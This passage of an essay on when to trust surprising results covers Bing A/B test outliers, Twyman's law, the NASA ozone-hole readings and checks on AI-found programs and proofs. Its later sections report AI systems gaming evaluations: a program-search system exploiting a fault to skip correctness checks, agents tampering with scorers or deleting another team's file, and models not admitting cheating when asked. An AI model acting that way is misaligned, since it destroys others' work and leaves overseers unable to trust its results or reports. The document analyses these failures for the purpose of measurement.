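A gain of 2.39 standard errors would pass the usual test of statistical significance, but the estimate should shrink by about four fifths. A gain of 6.7 standard errors should shrink by only about a twentieth. The normal model shrinks both by around 60 per cent, which is too little for the smaller gain and far too much for the larger one.

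*The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, quotes a later version of the study as finding that the top 2 per cent of Bing's ideas produced 74.8 per cent of the historical gains. In a sample of 1,466, that is about 29 ideas. If Bing had dismissed those results as too good to be true, it would have lost about three quarters of its improvement.

Large gains also show up in small tests. The 2018 draft estimates that a test with 1 million users is worth 75 per cent as much as one with 20 million. The published version, by Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), concludes that a company whose ideas produce results with very fat tails should try more ideas, even if each test is smaller.

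The advice to believe outliers depends on how the researchers prepared the data. They first removed every test with signs of a fault, such as a suspicious difference in the number of users between the two groups, because a few faulty tests could make normally distributed effects look fat-tailed. Any faulty tests they missed could still do this. The estimates therefore describe extreme results that had already passed a check for faults.

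How heavy the tail is also depends on the measure. For two measures of long-run engagement, which Bing's engineers considered more important, the estimated exponents were about 4, so extreme effects were much rarer. An idea that greatly improves the success rate may therefore do less for the company's ultimate goals.

### Twyman's law

Twyman's law, named after the market researcher Tony Twyman, states that "any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong". The best evidence for it comes from people who run many tests. Kohavi (2023) writes in *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test* of invoking the law many times at Microsoft and Airbnb, and finding a fault that invalidated the result "probably 9 out of 10 times". This is an estimate from memory, but Kohavi has seen tens of thousands of experiments.

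Cunningham (2026), in *Too Much Good News is Bad News*, reconciles the law with the Bing study, which recommends believing outliers, by separating luck from mistakes in setting up a test. Luck is normally distributed in a large test, so real effects have a fatter tail than luck, and a large gain is probably not luck. Setup mistakes have an even fatter tail than real effects. A gain of 2 per cent with a margin of 1 is therefore persuasive, but a gain of 50 per cent with the same margin probably means that somebody misconfigured the test.

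A sensible cutoff for suspicion therefore depends on how large real gains usually are. Kohavi and colleagues write that gains in large companies' tests are typically under 1 per cent and rarely exceed 2 or 3. They were sceptical of a marketing study that reported more clicks on rounded buttons than on square ones. *Power Analysis is Essential* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, shows that one of the study's experiments displayed the two designs in a ratio of 44 to 56. The probability of a split that uneven under equal random assignment is about 10⁻⁴⁶⁰, so the groups differed by more than chance and button shape. Three new experiments, one at SeaWorld Orlando and two on websites of the Norwegian retailer Coop, did not confirm the original gain.

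Counting the users in each group is a useful check because it doesn't involve the clicks. It can expose a broken test whether the reported gain is large or small, and the size of a real jackpot doesn't count against it. But it detects only faults that affect how users are assigned or counted.

*The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes how Bing's most valuable revenue idea first looked like an error. In 2012, an employee proposed a new way to display advertisement headlines. Managers gave it a low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer tested it. Within hours, unusually high revenue set off an alert for results that were too good to be true. Such alerts usually indicate a bug, but the analysis found a real gain of 12 per cent, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone.

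Ignoring these alerts might be right nine times in ten and still be very expensive. If only one alert in a hundred led to an idea worth $100 million a year, the average alert would be worth $1 million a year, enough to pay for a good deal of checking.

Kohavi and Thomke also recommend repeating surprising tests. In 2013, slightly different text colors on Bing appeared to help users find what they wanted, and faster. Designers doubted the result, so Microsoft repeated the test with 32 million users and got similar results. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a persistent fault in the system could still explain both results. Another of their examples was repeated in a different country. Opening Hotmail in a new tab increased clicks on the MSN home page by 8.9 per cent among 900,000 British users in 2008, and a test on 2.7 million Americans two years later gave similar results.

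A striking result may never be confirmed or refuted if nobody repeats the test. Kohavi suspects that luck explains why a button's click rate rose from 0.91 to 1.59 per cent in a test that changed its text from "Get started" to "Watch a demo". Kohavi cites a p-value of 0.02, meaning a 2 per cent chance of a difference this large if the text had no effect. But with the reported 22,000 or so visitors in each group, the rates are more than six standard errors apart, so either some of the figures are wrong or luck is a poor explanation. The company's page still showed the old text when Kohavi visited it, which suggests that the company had doubts too.

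### The Antarctic ozone readings

Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, called it a myth that NASA failed to discover the Antarctic ozone hole because its software threw away the low readings. He said the story, which is often told against robust statistics, began with a colleague's mistaken answer in a television interview. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim had written to NASA to trace the story, and he printed McPeters's reply in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990).

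According to McPeters, the software flagged total ozone readings below 180 Dobson units as possible errors but did not delete them. The satellite instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, some of them inevitably faulty, and no reliable reading that low existed before 1983. The rule used a fixed limit rather than one of the robust estimators described earlier.

Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, give a further reason for the limit. The software calculated ozone by comparing the satellite's measurements with standard atmospheric profiles, which covered only 200 to 650 units, and it could not reliably process data far outside that range. They write that this caused a "large rejection of data" over Antarctica until the team extended the profiles. The popular story is therefore partly right. The software did keep true readings out of the normal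 results, but the team could still recover them.

The team noticed the anomaly because the number of flagged readings rose suddenly. It had a backlog of about nine months, so it processed the October 1983 data around June 1984, and it found the anomaly within hours. Scattered errors would not normally increase so sharply in one region and season. The same reasoning applies to the slot machine. If the learner has a reliable limit on the error rate, too many 500s can rule out errors as the only explanation.

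After ruling out a satellite fault, the team looked for a second source. The South Pole ground station had reported about 300 units, the normal value, where the satellite showed less than 180. But the station was wrong because it had measured at the wrong wavelengths. A British station at Halley Bay had correct low readings, but its data were not in the shared archive. RealClimate (2017) likewise reports that the team investigated the flags and could not get the British data.

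New South Pole data confirmed the satellite readings in October 1984, and the NASA team submitted a conference abstract that December. The British scientists published first, in May 1985. McPeters and Bhartia worked on the NASA project, so they had an interest in defending it, but an abstract submitted five months before the British paper is hard to reconcile with the claim that NASA found the low values only afterwards.

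By this account, flagging the readings caused little delay by itself. The faulty check added about four months, and the processing backlog added more. An earlier chance to compare the data came in October 1983, when a British scientist wrote to a NASA center to ask whether satellites could confirm the low readings. That center did not handle the satellite data, and the team had not yet processed them anyway.

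### Two results from program search

Several AI systems search for better programs by having a language model write candidates, score them automatically and build on the best. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that such a system had made common operations on graphics processors 10 to 100 times as fast. Outside programmers ran some of the published code and found that one supposedly much faster program was slower than the ordinary version. The company then acknowledged that the system had exploited a fault in the evaluation software that let some programs avoid the correctness check.

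In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49, and researchers had been trying for decades to lower that number.

Anyone can check this result without DeepMind's software, because the method is a fixed list of coefficients. Multiplying out its formulas gives, for each of the 16 entries of the answer, the coefficient of every product of an entry from one matrix and an entry from the other. These 4,096 coefficients can be compared with the definition of matrix multiplication in exact arithmetic, so there is no measurement error. The check doesn't establish how new the method is. Older methods need even fewer multiplications when the entries are ordinary numbers, but they can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices in the same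 way.

A check outside the original scoring system showed which of the two results was real. Sakana AI's programs ran in an environment where they could interfere with their own evaluation, whereas a list of coefficients cannot affect the arithmetic used to check it. A limit on plausible speedups would also have raised suspicion about Sakana AI's result, since programmers had already optimized many of these operations. But it could not have shown which of the faster programs were correct.

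### A proof that a computer checked

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to read, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein later confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version with separate computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

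The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step against fixed logical rules. Readers still have to confirm that the theorem's statement and definitions express the real hypothesis, and that the proof adds no unproved assumptions. Those parts are short compared with the proof. The checking program applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, and other programs can repeat the check.

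A check with a low false-positive rate can make even a very improbable result credible. Suppose only one in 10,000 announced proofs of a famous conjecture is correct. If a check passes every correct proof and one in a million wrong ones, a proof that passes has about a 99 per cent chance of being correct. If the check passed 5 per cent of wrong proofs, the chance would be only 0.2 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why people could accept such an extreme result within a day, while a 50 per cent gain in an A/B test would need a long investigation.

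### How often agents cheat on tests

AI agents often get high scores without doing the work properly. The security company Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates published in December 2026 ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon was 8.0 per cent.

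Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent asked to free space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. A reward based only on the space freed would have counted this as a success.

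These rates count cheating among all runs, so they are not contamination fractions for training. Judging a high reward requires the share of rewarded runs that involved cheating. If an agent cheats in 8 per cent of runs and the verifier rewards every cheat, the share of rewards that are false depends on how often the agent succeeds honestly in its other runs.

| Honest success rate in the other runs | Share of rewards that are false |
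|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 2% | 81% |

If the verifier catches every cheat, the share is zero in all three rows. The share can also rise during training if the model learns to cheat more often, whereas Gray Swan tests finished models. An average over scenarios can also hide large differences. A rate of 8 per cent could come from an agent that cheats in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23.

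METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* that at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks requiring eight hours or more involved cheating. This figure is closer to a contamination fraction because it counts cheating among successes, but it comes from evaluations of hard tasks and does not measure how often training rewarded cheating.

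Rates also vary with the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that all five models cheated in a set of cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Most did not admit it when asked, so an agent's own account is a poor check on its results.

### Jackpots that nobody rechecked

Records of surprising results undercount the real jackpots that people dismissed, because usually nothing happens to reveal the mistake. The headline idea at Bing became known as an undervalued success only because an engineer eventually tested it. False jackpots that people accept are easier to discover, since others may run the code or notice that the promised revenue never arrives.

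The 2018 Bing draft reports that in one area of the company, about 20 per cent of developed ideas failed a preliminary screening and never reached an A/B test. The screening scores seemed to predict test results poorly, so the rejected ideas may have been about as good as the rest. If the same were true across the whole sample, Bing would have dropped about 370 ideas in addition to the 1,466 it tested. Around seven of them would have been as valuable as the 29 or so that produced most of the gains. Azevedo and colleagues had no data on ideas that Bing dropped before testing, so this is only a guess.

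Kohavi's nine-in-ten figure has a similar limitation. A fault invalidates a test, but it does not show that the idea was worthless. Unless someone fixes the fault and reruns the test, a real gain will look like one more confirmation of Twyman's law. Extreme results also get more scrutiny than ordinary ones, so the faults people found can't show how much more common faults are among extreme results.

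Even in the ozone record, some readings went unexplained for years. Bhartia and McPeters note that a satellite launched in 1970 occasionally measured lower ozone over Antarctica than anywhere else in the world, and that nobody could tell at the time whether those values were errors. An organization would have to retest a random sample of the results it dismissed, including some that looked obviously wrong, to estimate how many real jackpots it loses.
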